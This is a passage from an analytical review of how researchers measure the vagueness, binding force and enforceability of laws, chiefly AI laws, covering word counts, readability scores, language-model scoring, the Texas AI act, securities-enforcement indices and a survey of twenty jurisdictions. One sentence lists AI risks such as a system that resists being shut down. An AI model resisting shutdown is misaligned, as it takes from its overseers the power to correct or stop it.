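Osnabrügge and Vannoni apply the measure to whole laws, where some of these errors may cancel out. They checked it on two directives that experts consider badly drafted, on working time and parental leave. These scored 2.21 and 2.53, both above average, but two examples are a weak test. Across the 21 directives, those with higher scores also tended to have weaker compliance, so the measure may capture something real about whole laws, though it can't show how vague a single clause is.

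### Counting binding words

Scholars at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University launched the RegData project in 2012. It counts five terms in regulations: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". The Mercatus Center's *A Snapshot of Regulatory Restrictions in the Great Lakes Region* calls these terms restrictions because they indicate an obligation to comply.

The count is most useful for following one body of law over time. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) used the same five terms to track US federal regulations in the first year of President Trump's second term, and found 9,751 fewer restrictions, a fall of 0.87 percent. Federal agencies write in much the same way from year to year, so the fall probably reflects a small reduction in binding sentences. The count doesn't measure how much those sentences had cost anyone.

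Differences in drafting style can easily distort comparisons between countries. *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics* (Alschner 2021) examines five laws that drafting experts rewrote in plain language while trying to keep the substance the same. One was New Zealand's commercial law, which originally contained "shall" 283 times and "must" 25 times. The new version had no "shall" and 124 uses of "must". The combined count fell by 60 percent, although the text was only 4 percent shorter and the drafters did not intend to remove any duties. A researcher who relied on these counts and treated the two versions as laws from different countries would wrongly conclude that one country regulated far less.

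Word searches also miss duties. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), searched for binding words and then made a second pass through each section. In one proposed rule, the search found 569 duties and the second pass found another 278, typically in passive sentences or inside definitions. The study also checked 66 of the extracted duties by hand. Three were sentences of the form "EPA may publish", which give the agency a choice and require nothing of companies.

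In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) counted duty statements in the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. They did this while building a system that checks whether organisations comply with these laws.

| Law | Duty statements | Articles | Duty statements per article | Conditions per duty statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
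| EU AI Act | 1,683 | 113 | 14.9 | 0.41 |
| GDPR | 986 | 99 | 10.0 | 0.60 |
| Korean data protection act | 353 | 76 | 4.6 | 2.70 |

The AI Act has about three times as many duty statements per article as the Korean law, but that does not make it three times as strict. Splitting every article of the AI Act in two would halve the rate without changing any duty. Many of the Act's duties fall on the Commission, national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, so they add nothing to what a developer must do. The count also gives a duty to fill in a form the same weight as a ban on a product.

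The rate is no better as a sign of clarity, since "shall take appropriate measures" and "shall report within 72 hours" each count once. The Korean law has many more conditions per duty, but these are just as hard to interpret, because a condition can weaken a duty by exempting people from it or clarify it by specifying when it applies.

Kim and colleagues do not explain what they counted as a duty statement. Their term, "deontic", usually covers permissions and prohibitions as well as obligations, so the totals may include many sentences that impose no duty. They use the totals to show that the Korean law has a more complicated logical structure, and the totals are better suited to that than to ranking laws by strictness.

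### Grammar and readability

Osnabrügge and Vannoni also measured complexity as the percentage of words that modify nouns, using a parser to identify each word's grammatical role. These modifiers make it harder for a reader to find the subject, verb and object. They made up 6.6 percent of the words in the average directive, and a third of the words in one example sentence about "particularly cruel actions".

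However, a modifier often makes a rule more exact. "A serious incident" is more complex than "an incident" on this measure, but it covers fewer events. The vagueness and complexity scores were not closely correlated across the directives, which supports treating them as separate properties.

Readability formulas need even less information. The best known, Flesch-Kincaid, estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

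grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Alschner tested this formula and Shannon entropy on the five rewritten laws. Shannon entropy measures how varied and unpredictable a text's words are. If the two measures work, their scores should reflect the experts' improvements.

| Law | Flesch-Kincaid, before and after | Entropy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis city charter | 24.9 → 12.6 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
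| New Zealand commercial law | 29.2 → 19.8 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| South African equality act, one section | 37.8 → 11.7 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Australian takeover code | 47.3 → 23.5 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| UK timeshare act | 23.3 → 15.7 | 0.87 → 0.88 |

Flesch-Kincaid scores improved for all five laws, while entropy changed little and in no consistent direction. Alschner suggests that entropy may reflect the subject matter, which stayed the same, or may be a poor measure of legal complexity.

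Alschner takes the result as validating Flesch-Kincaid for legal texts. That somewhat overstates it, because plain-language drafters learn to write short sentences, which the formula scores as easier to read. The test shows that the drafters followed their training. It involved no readers, so it cannot show that anyone understood the new laws better.

Vague duties, such as acting without "undue delay", can be very easy to read. The sentence "You must take due care" scores −1.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, below the first year of school. Sentence length is also a limited measure of vagueness. Stefopoulou and Karkatsoulis (2025) found in *EU Regulatory Quality Index* that 61 recent EU directives averaged 38.6 words per sentence, almost twice the 20 that the EU's own writing guidance recommends. This is a good reason to shorten the sentences, but it doesn't show how many of the duties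 are open to dispute.

### Comparing vocabularies

Some researchers compare the whole vocabulary of two laws instead of searching for words chosen in advance. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) compares the EU AI Act with four executive orders on AI that President Trump issued in 2025. Its main method gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. "High-risk", "provider" and "compliance" stood out in the AI Act, and "national", "promote" and "support" in the orders. Nizza concludes that Europe relies on formal legal duties, and the United States on political direction and official discretion.

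The difference may be real, but this comparison cannot establish it because the texts are different types of document. The AI Act is legislation that imposes duties on companies. In an executive order, the president instructs federal agencies, so it would contain few words about companies' compliance in any country. The orders also cover different subjects, including exports and permits for data centres. A fairer test would compare the AI Act with California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which also impose duties on developers. If the vocabularies still differed as much, the country would be a more plausible explanation than it is now.

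A higher weight for "shall" does not necessarily mean that a text is more binding or imposes proportionally more duties. The word has a weight of 0.71 in the orders and 0.36 in the AI Act, but Nizza explains that in the orders it mostly expresses the president's authority over officials. Part of the gap may also come from the calculation, because the standard version of the method scales each word's weight against the other words in the same text. "Shall" therefore gets a lower weight in the AI Act if words like "system" and "provider" appear very often there.

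Nizza also asked four chatbots for "well-reasoned value judgments" on the quality of the texts. A second program then measured how positive the answers sounded. Answers from Mistral, a European chatbot, were more positive about the AI Act, while those from the three American chatbots were more positive about the orders. The test used only four chatbots and no scoring scale, so its results reveal little about either text. The task would have to be much more specific for a model's answers to serve as measurements.

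### Language models as scorers

To get a usable score, researchers give the model a prompt, or written instructions, containing the provision and a codebook of scoring rules. They ask for a score and a reason. A codebook for precision might assign 2 points to a provision that fixes the required conduct with a number, date or closed list, 1 point to one that lists factors to consider, and 0 to one that leaves the matter to judgement. The model should then give "within seventy-two hours" 2 points and "without undue delay" 0. Researchers repeat this for every provision and compare a sample of the scores with those of human experts.

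What a model counts depends on its prompt. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of US rulemaking, instructs its model to extract "any statement that imposes, permits, or prohibits an action on a specific actor", and to ignore the introductory discussion and use only the text that will become law. Without the second instruction, a model scoring the EU AI Act could count sentences from its long, non-binding preamble. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies* (Weber-Fares, Cochlin and colleagues, 2026) describes early tests at Temple University in which small changes to a prompt noticeably improved accuracy. Researchers therefore need to publish the exact prompt and model version with each score, though others may still be unable to repeat the work once the company retires the model.

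The most thorough test on statutes uses a survey of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile each year. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) turned the survey into test questions, such as whether a state lets claimants have income tax withheld from their benefits. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues then asked three research tools that use language models 1,647 yes-or-no questions.

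The answers from the researchers' own tool, STARA, matched the attorneys' on 83 percent of the questions. The commercial tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw matched on 64 and 58 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent. STARA did better partly because it attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and surrounding sections to a provision before the model processes it.

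Many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be omissions by the attorneys, so human coding is not a perfect standard for judging software. For example, STARA found five states that the official survey had missed, all with programmes or laws supporting unemployed people who start a business. After such corrections, its accuracy rose to 92 percent. That figure may be slightly too high, because Afane and colleagues rechecked only the answers on which STARA and the attorneys disagreed, and an error that both had made would still count as correct.

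These questions are about whether a provision exists, which is easier to judge than how vague it is. Labelling a provision's type is also fairly easy. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models correctly labelled every legal term they extracted as an obligation, permission or prohibition. They were worse at finding the terms, and even the best run missed 16 percent of those in the reference version.

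Experts disagree more when a task requires judgement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated how well descriptions of AI systems complied with articles of the EU AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For one credit-scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1, so no model could agree closely with all three. The realistic aim is for a model to agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the best models it tested had reached this level. On one set of texts, agreement with the original coders was about 0.44 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.45 among the coders. However, the texts were not statutes, and matching human coders who often disagree does not make a score reliable.

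### Measuring disagreement directly

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure something much closer to vagueness. They describe a set of cases and ask many people whether a rule permits each one. In simplified form, if p is the share of people who answer yes, the disagreement on a case is:

d = 4 × p × (1 − p)

A case's disagreement score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. A rule's score is the average over all the cases. Suppose 30 people judge three incident reports under the "undue delay" standard. All 30 accept a report made the next morning, 15 accept one made after six days, and nobody accepts one made after a year. The three disagreement scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the rule scores 0.33. Under a 72-hour deadline, everyone would probably agree on all three reports, and the rule would score 0.

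In the main experiment, American adults judged 20 real campus controversies under 20 possible university speech policies, with 30 people rating each policy. The researchers then tried to predict the scores with software. A dictionary of concrete and abstract words was almost useless, and asking a language model to rate each policy's ambiguity worked only slightly better. The best method had a model play 30 different people and judge invented cases one by one. Its ranking of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking.

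This suggests that a model should apply a law to cases before it scores the law's vagueness. When a model rates vagueness directly from an overall impression, its rating tends to depend on how decisive the wording sounds. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote policies that sounded more or less ambiguous than they were, and the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse order of their actual ambiguity. The researchers designed this test to expose that weakness, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in real laws.

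The score depends on which cases the researcher chooses. A researcher who picked only next-morning and year-late reports would find no vagueness in "undue delay", so scores from different sets of cases are not comparable. People may also disagree because of their politics rather than the wording, particularly about campus speech. The raters were members of the public, but a measure for AI laws should use lawyers and regulators, and nobody has yet shown that simulated ones would disagree about the same cases as real ones.

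### Definitions, cross-references, guidance and translation

Any method that scores one sentence at a time can miss text elsewhere in the law that settles what the sentence means. "Serious incident" sounds vague in the AI Act's reporting duty, but Article 3 defines it by listing outcomes such as death and serious damage to property. The definition makes the duty more exact, but a dictionary count would treat it as making the law vaguer because it contains "or" and "indirectly".

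Cross-references cause similar trouble, because a duty may depend on an exception many pages away. Even experts find them hard. In *ComplianceNLP* (2026), three compliance specialists labelled sentences from financial regulations, and their agreement was 0.89 on the type of duty but 0.78 on which provision a reference pointed to. Kim and colleagues count only 69 internal cross-references in the AI Act. They probably used a narrow definition, because a single clause of the Act's 2026 amendment has more than a dozen.

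Guidance and court decisions can make a duty clearer without changing the law's text. The EU's voluntary code gave companies deadlines in days for reporting incidents, but a program that reads only the Act would produce the same score before and after the code appeared. Researchers can have the program read these documents too, but they then have to decide whether they are scoring the statute or the whole body of rules around it.

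Translation affects word counts most of all. The AI Act has 24 language versions with equal legal force. The French version states most duties in the ordinary present tense, where the English uses "shall", so a search for French equivalents of "must" would find far fewer duties in the same law. Counting words in an English translation of a Korean or Japanese statute partly measures the translator's habits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used models to translate laws from Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, then checked for differences by having the translations translated back. It also kept the original wording beside the English so that a reader who knows the language can check each coding decision.

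## What makes a duty enforceable, and how is that scored?

A binding, precise duty can still have little force if nobody can notice a breach or act on it. Following one breach through a real statute is the simplest way to see what a law must provide.

### From a breach to a remedy

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Suppose a letting company in Houston sets up its tenant-screening software to reject applicants of one religion. The company will face consequences only if the law provides what is needed at each of six steps.

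| Step | What the text must supply | What the Texas Act supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible | An identified duty-holder | Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas |
| The conduct breaks the duty | Conduct that an outsider can check | A ban that depends on intent |
| Someone finds out | Reports, audits, access to systems or protection for whistleblowers | An online complaint form |
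| An authority acts | A body with power over the firm | The state attorney general, who can demand information after a complaint |
| The breach costs the firm something | A sanction large enough to matter | Up to $200,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| The victim gets redress | A route for affected people | No right to sue under the Act |

Detection is a weak step here because the rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The Act requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose their use of AI, but not private landlords. If nobody complains, the attorney general cannot use the Act's power to demand information, and the penalties are irrelevant. Rejected job applicants face a further obstacle because the complaint form is for consumers, and the Act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

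If the applicant does complain, the attorney general can ask for a description of the system's purpose and data, the company's performance metrics, and any other documents reasonably necessary to investigate. Proving the breach is still hard. Figures showing that the software rejects far more people of one religion are not enough, because under the Act a disparate impact does not by itself prove intent. Even if there is evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, the company gets 60 days to fix the breach before the attorney general can sue. Any penalty goes to the state. The Act gives the applicant no claim of her own, though she may have one under general housing law.

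The investigation may matter more than the penalty. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out that the Act prohibits only a few intentional harms but expands the state's investigatory powers, and they expect many private companies to face regulatory review as a result. A company might change its software to avoid such a review even if it did not much fear losing in court.

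### Why an average misleads

Suppose a scorer marks each of the six steps from 0 to 1. One law gets 1 for every step except detection, where it gets 0. Another gets 0.6 for every step.

| Law | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks, but no means of detection | 0.83 | 0 |
| Moderate marks throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average ranks the first law higher because it lets a large fine make up for a lack of detection. In practice a fine can't do that, and a company that breaks the first law in secret would face no penalty. If a breach has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, and the authority pursues half the breaches it learns about and wins half of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5 percent. A $200,000 penalty then has an expected cost of $5,000. If the chance of detection falls to zero, so does the expected cost, however large the penalty.

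Scoring a duty by its lowest mark alone also has problems. A single scoring mistake can decide the result, and the method can treat alternatives as if they were all necessary. For example, an authority can learn of a breach from an audit, a whistleblower or a complaint, and one of these may be enough. A better rule would take the highest mark among the alternatives within each step, and then the lowest of those marks across the steps. Private lawsuits need similar treatment, because they give victims redress and can also replace a regulator that does nothing.

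### Formal powers or staff and money?

Scholars of securities law, which governs the sale of shares and bonds, have argued for two decades about how to score enforcement. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to complete a questionnaire about the rules for selling new shares to the public. They turned the answers into three indices, each running from 0 to 1:

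- *Disclosure* averages six items, such as whether a company must report what it pays its directors.
- *Liability* measures how easily investors can recover losses caused by a misleading prospectus. A country gets 1 if investors need only show that the prospectus was misleading, two-thirds if they must also show that they relied on it or that it caused their loss, and one-third if they must also prove negligence. It gets 0 if they must prove intent or gross negligence, or cannot recover at all.
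- *Public enforcement* averages five parts: the regulator's independence and focus, its power to make rules, its power to investigate, its power to order companies to stop or correct violations, and criminal sanctions.

La Porta and colleagues compared the indices with seven measures of stock market development, including the market's size and the value of new share issues. They controlled for national income, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights under company law. Stronger disclosure rules went with more developed markets on all seven measures, and stronger liability rules on six. Public enforcement was significant for only two, and for none when all three indices were in the same analysis. They concluded that laws help markets mainly by making private enforcement easier. In an earlier draft with the same title, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) had found that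 public enforcement did benefit markets, so the result may depend on how they built the index or the analysis.

The public enforcement index also shows how averaging can hide a missing power. Turkey scored 0.63, above the 49-country mean of 0.52, although its regulator got 0 for the power to order companies to stop or correct violations. Using the lowest component score instead of the average would expose that gap, but it would also reduce the United Kingdom's score from 0.68 to 0. The British regulator got 0 for independence and focus because it supervised banks as well as stock markets and the government could appoint and dismiss its members. A regulator like that can still punish fraud, so using the lowest score makes sense only for steps that enforcement cannot do without.

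Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, objected that many regulators never use their formal powers. They measured securities regulators' resources instead, using staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of national income. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

Scoring formal powers and measuring resources can give opposite results for the same country. France scored 0.77 for formal powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the mean. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers but well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 regulators per million people, while Spain, with an economy of similar size, had just over eight.

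Jackson and Roe then repeated the earlier analysis for four measures of market size, using resources either in place of formal powers or alongside them. Resources were statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, and formal powers in 3 of 12. In a separate set of tests, resources did about as well as disclosure rules and better than liability rules. These results weakened but did not disappear when Jackson and Roe reduced the influence of unusual countries.

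Such a correlation can't show that spending on regulators makes markets grow. Shareholders may demand a well-funded regulator, and Jackson and Roe thought causation probably ran both ways. Later studies avoid some of this difficulty by following one regulator over time. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) examined the US Securities and Exchange Commission from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that firms complied better after its resources increased. Jackson and Jeffery Zhang review the research in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) and conclude that newer studies have established that enforcement affects markets. Jackson is defending his own earlier finding, but the American compliance study supports him.

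The dispute suggests scoring formal powers and resources separately for AI laws. A poor measure can also lead to bad policy advice. The World Bank had used the results for formal powers to advise countries that public enforcement mattered less than private enforcement. Even two careful indices of formal powers may disagree. Jackson and Roe found a correlation of −0.11 between La Porta and colleagues' index and another prominent one, meaning that the two were practically unrelated.

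Measures of a regulator's resources would need adapting for AI. The EU has about 450 million people, so the 36 staff of the European Commission's AI evaluation unit come to 0.08 per million, a tiny fraction of Spain's figure for securities. But the unit deals with relatively few model developers, so staff per regulated company would be a fairer measure. Jackson and Roe considered counting fines and lawsuits instead, but these are hard to interpret, because a regulator that brings few cases may be idle or may be so formidable that companies obey it.

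### A framework for national AI policy

In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues published one of the most detailed frameworks for scoring AI policy. It uses 25 criteria in five categories to score a country's "portfolio" of official instruments, which can include statutes, guidance, strategies and budgets.

| Category | Number of criteria | Weight of each criterion in the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk governance and safety | 5 | 4% |
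| Effectiveness and feasibility | 6 | 3.3% |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 5 | 4% |
| User rights, protection and agency | 4 | 5% |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 5 | 4% |

Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, and scorers choose one of five levels, or "anchors", for each:

1. *Absent*: a defined search finds no relevant provision.
2. *Minimal or vague*: the portfolio acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment.
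3. *Basic or partial*: there is a concrete provision, but important details are missing.
4. *Substantial or clear*: clear provisions cover the main points and explain how the commitment works.
5. *Comprehensive or specified*: the provisions are detailed, and name the responsible body and procedure.

Scorers must cite the provision behind each score and give the highest level whose whole description fits. If they cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because a decree is unavailable or they can't translate it reliably, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. The framework leaves that item out and rescales the remaining weights. Suppose three of a criterion's four parts score 4. If the fourth is absent, it scores 1 and the average is 3.25, but if it is not scorable, the average is 4. This stops countries from losing marks for untranslated documents, but it could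 also reward a government that publishes little, so Prabhakar and colleagues require scorers to report the share of items they could score.

Enforceability is one of the six criteria under effectiveness and feasibility. It has four equally weighted parts.

| Part | Lowest score (1) | Highest score (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Current technology cannot meet most requirements | Current or near-future technology can meet them all |
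| Compliance monitoring | No mechanisms | Comprehensive mechanisms, including regular audits and reporting |
| Enforcement mechanisms | No mechanisms or penalties | Comprehensive mechanisms with a range of penalties |
| Legal status and force | A strategy or white paper with no legal obligations | A broad statute with strong, clearly defined powers and penalties |

Other criteria cover further parts of enforcement, including the regulator's authority, staff and funding, and affected people's access to redress. Precision gets surprisingly little attention. The only sub-criterion under "clarity and specificity" measures how detailed the policy's implementation plan is, so a country could score well on it with a good timetable and very vague duties.

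Averaging also means that enforcement barely affects the overall score. Each part of the enforceability criterion carries a weight of 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120. If a country abolished every penalty and its score for enforcement mechanisms fell from 5 to 1, its overall score would fall by only 4/120, or 0.03 on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results for reasons like this, but the category score would still fall by only 0.17.

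The paper illustrates one part, legal status and force, with three instruments. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each get 5 because they are binding statutes. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, gets 2. Singapore's score clearly fits the description of that level, but a strict scorer could hesitate to give South Korea a 5, which requires "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties" as well as a statute. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, far below the EU's maximum. Legal form and the strength of the penalties should be scored as separate items.

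The wording of the levels will probably also cause disagreement, because scorers must distinguish "some" monitoring mechanisms from "well-defined" and "comprehensive" ones. La Porta and colleagues' liability scale is easier to apply, because each level corresponds to something an investor must prove in court.

Prabhakar and colleagues say the immediate next task is to have several independent scorers apply the framework to complete portfolios. The scores of 5, 5 and 2 therefore illustrate only one item out of many. They are not a ranking of the three countries' AI policies or an estimate of enforcement success.

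### Design features that strengthen or weaken a duty

General headings such as "enforcement mechanisms" can hide clauses that greatly affect how likely a company is to pay a penalty. Five such clauses recur in AI laws.

A *cure period* gives a company time to fix a violation before the authority can sue. In Texas it is 60 days from the attorney general's written notice. The company must fix the problem, document how it did so and change its policies to prevent a repeat. This can correct harmful conduct faster than a lawsuit would. But a company can also break the law for a year, fix the problem after the notice and pay nothing, so it has less reason to comply before someone complains. Some harm can't be undone. If the Houston letting company has already given the flat to somebody else, a court may have to decide whether the violation is "curable". The maximum penalty is $12,000 for a curable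 violation that the company fails to fix and $200,000 for one that can't be cured.

Texas also relies on the attorney general alone to enforce the Act. Agencies that license professionals can add sanctions, but only after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general. A single enforcer can apply the law consistently, and companies avoid opportunistic lawsuits. Jackson and Roe's results offer this approach some support, since public resources mattered more than liability rules in their tests. But their argument depends on the enforcer having staff and money, and the Act's enforcement provisions set aside neither. If the attorney general has other priorities, nobody else can bring a case under the Act.

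A *safe harbour* protects companies that follow a recognised standard. In the Texas version, a company must "substantially" comply with a recognised framework and must have discovered the violation through an internal review. The framework can be the generative AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, or another recognised one. The Act gives the same protection to companies that discover a violation through testing or feedback, even if they follow no framework. This encourages companies to look for problems, which could help with the weak detection step. But the clause does not expressly require them to fix or report what they find, and a company could try to use it to excuse a violation it knew about and left unfixed.

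*Grace periods* postpone enforcement after a duty has begun. The EU wrote its one-year delay for general-purpose models into the AI Act, while South Korea's grace period is a ministry policy. The US International Trade Administration says the Korean ministry is deferring both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year in all but exceptional cases. Deferring investigations is the bigger concession, because the ministry also loses the chance to learn how companies behave. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the ministry as aiming for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

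The deferral of sanctions under South Korea's AI Basic Act is due to end in January 2027, but an employers' federation has asked for an extension because the detailed criteria are still unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*). A score based on the statute alone would be the same with or without the deferral.

Finally, a *domestic representative* gives the authority a local contact when the company is abroad. South Korea may require a foreign AI company to appoint one if its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI services earn at least 10 billion won, or it averages a million daily users in the country. According to Cooley, the representative is legally responsible for answering government inquiries and handling safety reports. This makes it easier for the authority to act, but the sanction for not appointing a representative is weak.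 The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.003 percent of annual sales for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the fine for ignoring that order has the same limit.

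## What do existing comparisons of AI laws find?

Most comparisons of AI laws record whether a law contains something, such as a fine or a testing duty, without grading how exact or enforceable it is. Prabhakar and colleagues have a framework for finer grading, but they have published only illustrative scores for three instruments on one item. The most detailed comparison with full results is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and four colleagues published in August 2026.

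### Coding 101 instruments

Schwab and colleagues studied how governments regulate general-purpose models built by companies elsewhere. They excluded the United States and China and chose twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models: the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the Middle East; and India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though probably with less than the 10²⁶ computing operations that California's SB 53 sets as the threshold for a "frontier" model. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read,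 and they warn against generalising from it.

The researchers found 101 qualifying instruments, which could be statutes, decrees, guidelines, strategies or bills that existed by 30 July 2026. Each one either defined general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to such models, such as a system that resists being shut down. Laws about AI in general did not qualify, even strict ones.

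They then looked for provisions in four areas:

- *Systemic risk assessment* covers duties to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause very serious harm.
- *Evaluation and verification* covers duties to test a model or system, or to check claims about it.
- *Prohibitions* include any arrangements for monitoring and for detecting breaches.
- *Serious incident reporting* covers duties to notify someone after harm has occurred.

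Each record covers one relevant section of an instrument and shows who has the duty, how strong the wording is and whether the instrument is legally binding. Wording and legal force often differ, so it helps to record them separately. Most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements are in instruments that are not hard law.

A blank in a table of laws can mean that a country has no such rule or that nobody looked for one. To distinguish the two, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" only after they had searched official sources with a fixed set of terms, found nothing, and had an outside expert review their findings for the jurisdiction. South Africa had no qualifying instrument. Its government had withdrawn the only candidate, a draft AI policy, in April 2026.

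The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The absence count is hard to interpret because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations. Many of the absences must therefore refer to single instruments, so a country that publishes more guidelines can have more recorded absences even if its guidelines together cover everything.

The coding is also hard to check. One researcher covered each jurisdiction, and the paper reports no inter-coder agreement. Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, although a researcher compared every field with the original text. Anyone can access the lists of instruments, definitions and public bodies, but the provision records are available only on request. A second team might well get somewhat different totals, particularly where coders had to decide whether a clause was a recommendation or a requirement.

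### Wide coverage, little binding law

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. Three-quarters of these are from the EU (26), Brazil (18), the United Kingdom (12) and South Korea (8). Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. The ten apparently also include the UAE, whose only two binding provisions are in the data-protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

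Almost half of all the provisions are recommendations. Of these 181 recommendations, 126 come from bodies that have no enforcement powers.

The jurisdictions look much better when judged by how many areas they address. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four areas according to the paper's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. The difference may come from Taiwan, which has an evaluation provision in the results table but none in the text. Both totals seem to include Chile, whose only instrument is a bill that has been before the legislature since 2024. Eleven jurisdictions address all four areas, but only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in each area.

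Evaluation is the clearest example of wide coverage with little legal force. Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law, and only four of those six require an evaluation. One requires the EU's AI Office to carry out an assessment itself, and another requires audits of AI used in Brazilian courts. The other two, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to model developers.

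The abstract nevertheless states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, which conflicts with the paper's own count. Whether the EU is the only jurisdiction with such a duty depends on how one reads the Korean article. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would create such duties, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

Few of the evaluation provisions are precise. Most name a type of test but set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Ninety provide for self-assessment, thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. A company could therefore often satisfy such a provision by designing its own test and deciding what counts as a pass.

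### Why counting provisions misleads

Japan would rank ahead of South Korea by total number of provisions, 25 to 16, but behind it if only binding provisions were counted.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding provisions | Where the binding provisions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | Data-protection rules of a Dubai financial zone |
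| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Rules for online intermediaries |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree |
| Israel | 8 | 0 | None |

South Korea's binding provisions also work together. The AI Basic Act and its decree define the models they cover, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and impose duties to assess and manage risk. The United Kingdom has more binding provisions, but none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

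The Korean chain does not include incident reporting, which appears only in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The count also does not reflect the grace period during which the Korean ministry is deferring fines.

Japan's total of zero is also easy to misread. The dataset leaves out Japan's AI Promotion Act, which is a statute, presumably because the act has no provisions specific to general-purpose models. The five Japanese instruments in the dataset are four pieces of soft law and a strategy. One of the five, a guideline on government purchases of generative AI, sets testing requirements that suppliers must meet to get a contract. An expert the researchers interviewed said Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

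That point comes from one anonymous interview, but an expert reviewer made a similar one about the UAE, where a financial institution that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Financial regulators often have this influence because they already supervise the companies they advise. All five financial-sector instruments in the sample are soft law, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from regulators with enforcement powers.

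Drafting style also affects the totals. Each section of an instrument counts as one provision, so three duties count once if a legislature puts them in a single section and three times if it gives each its own. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their counts show where the text is dense, not where the duties are strong.

### Sanctions, detection and powers

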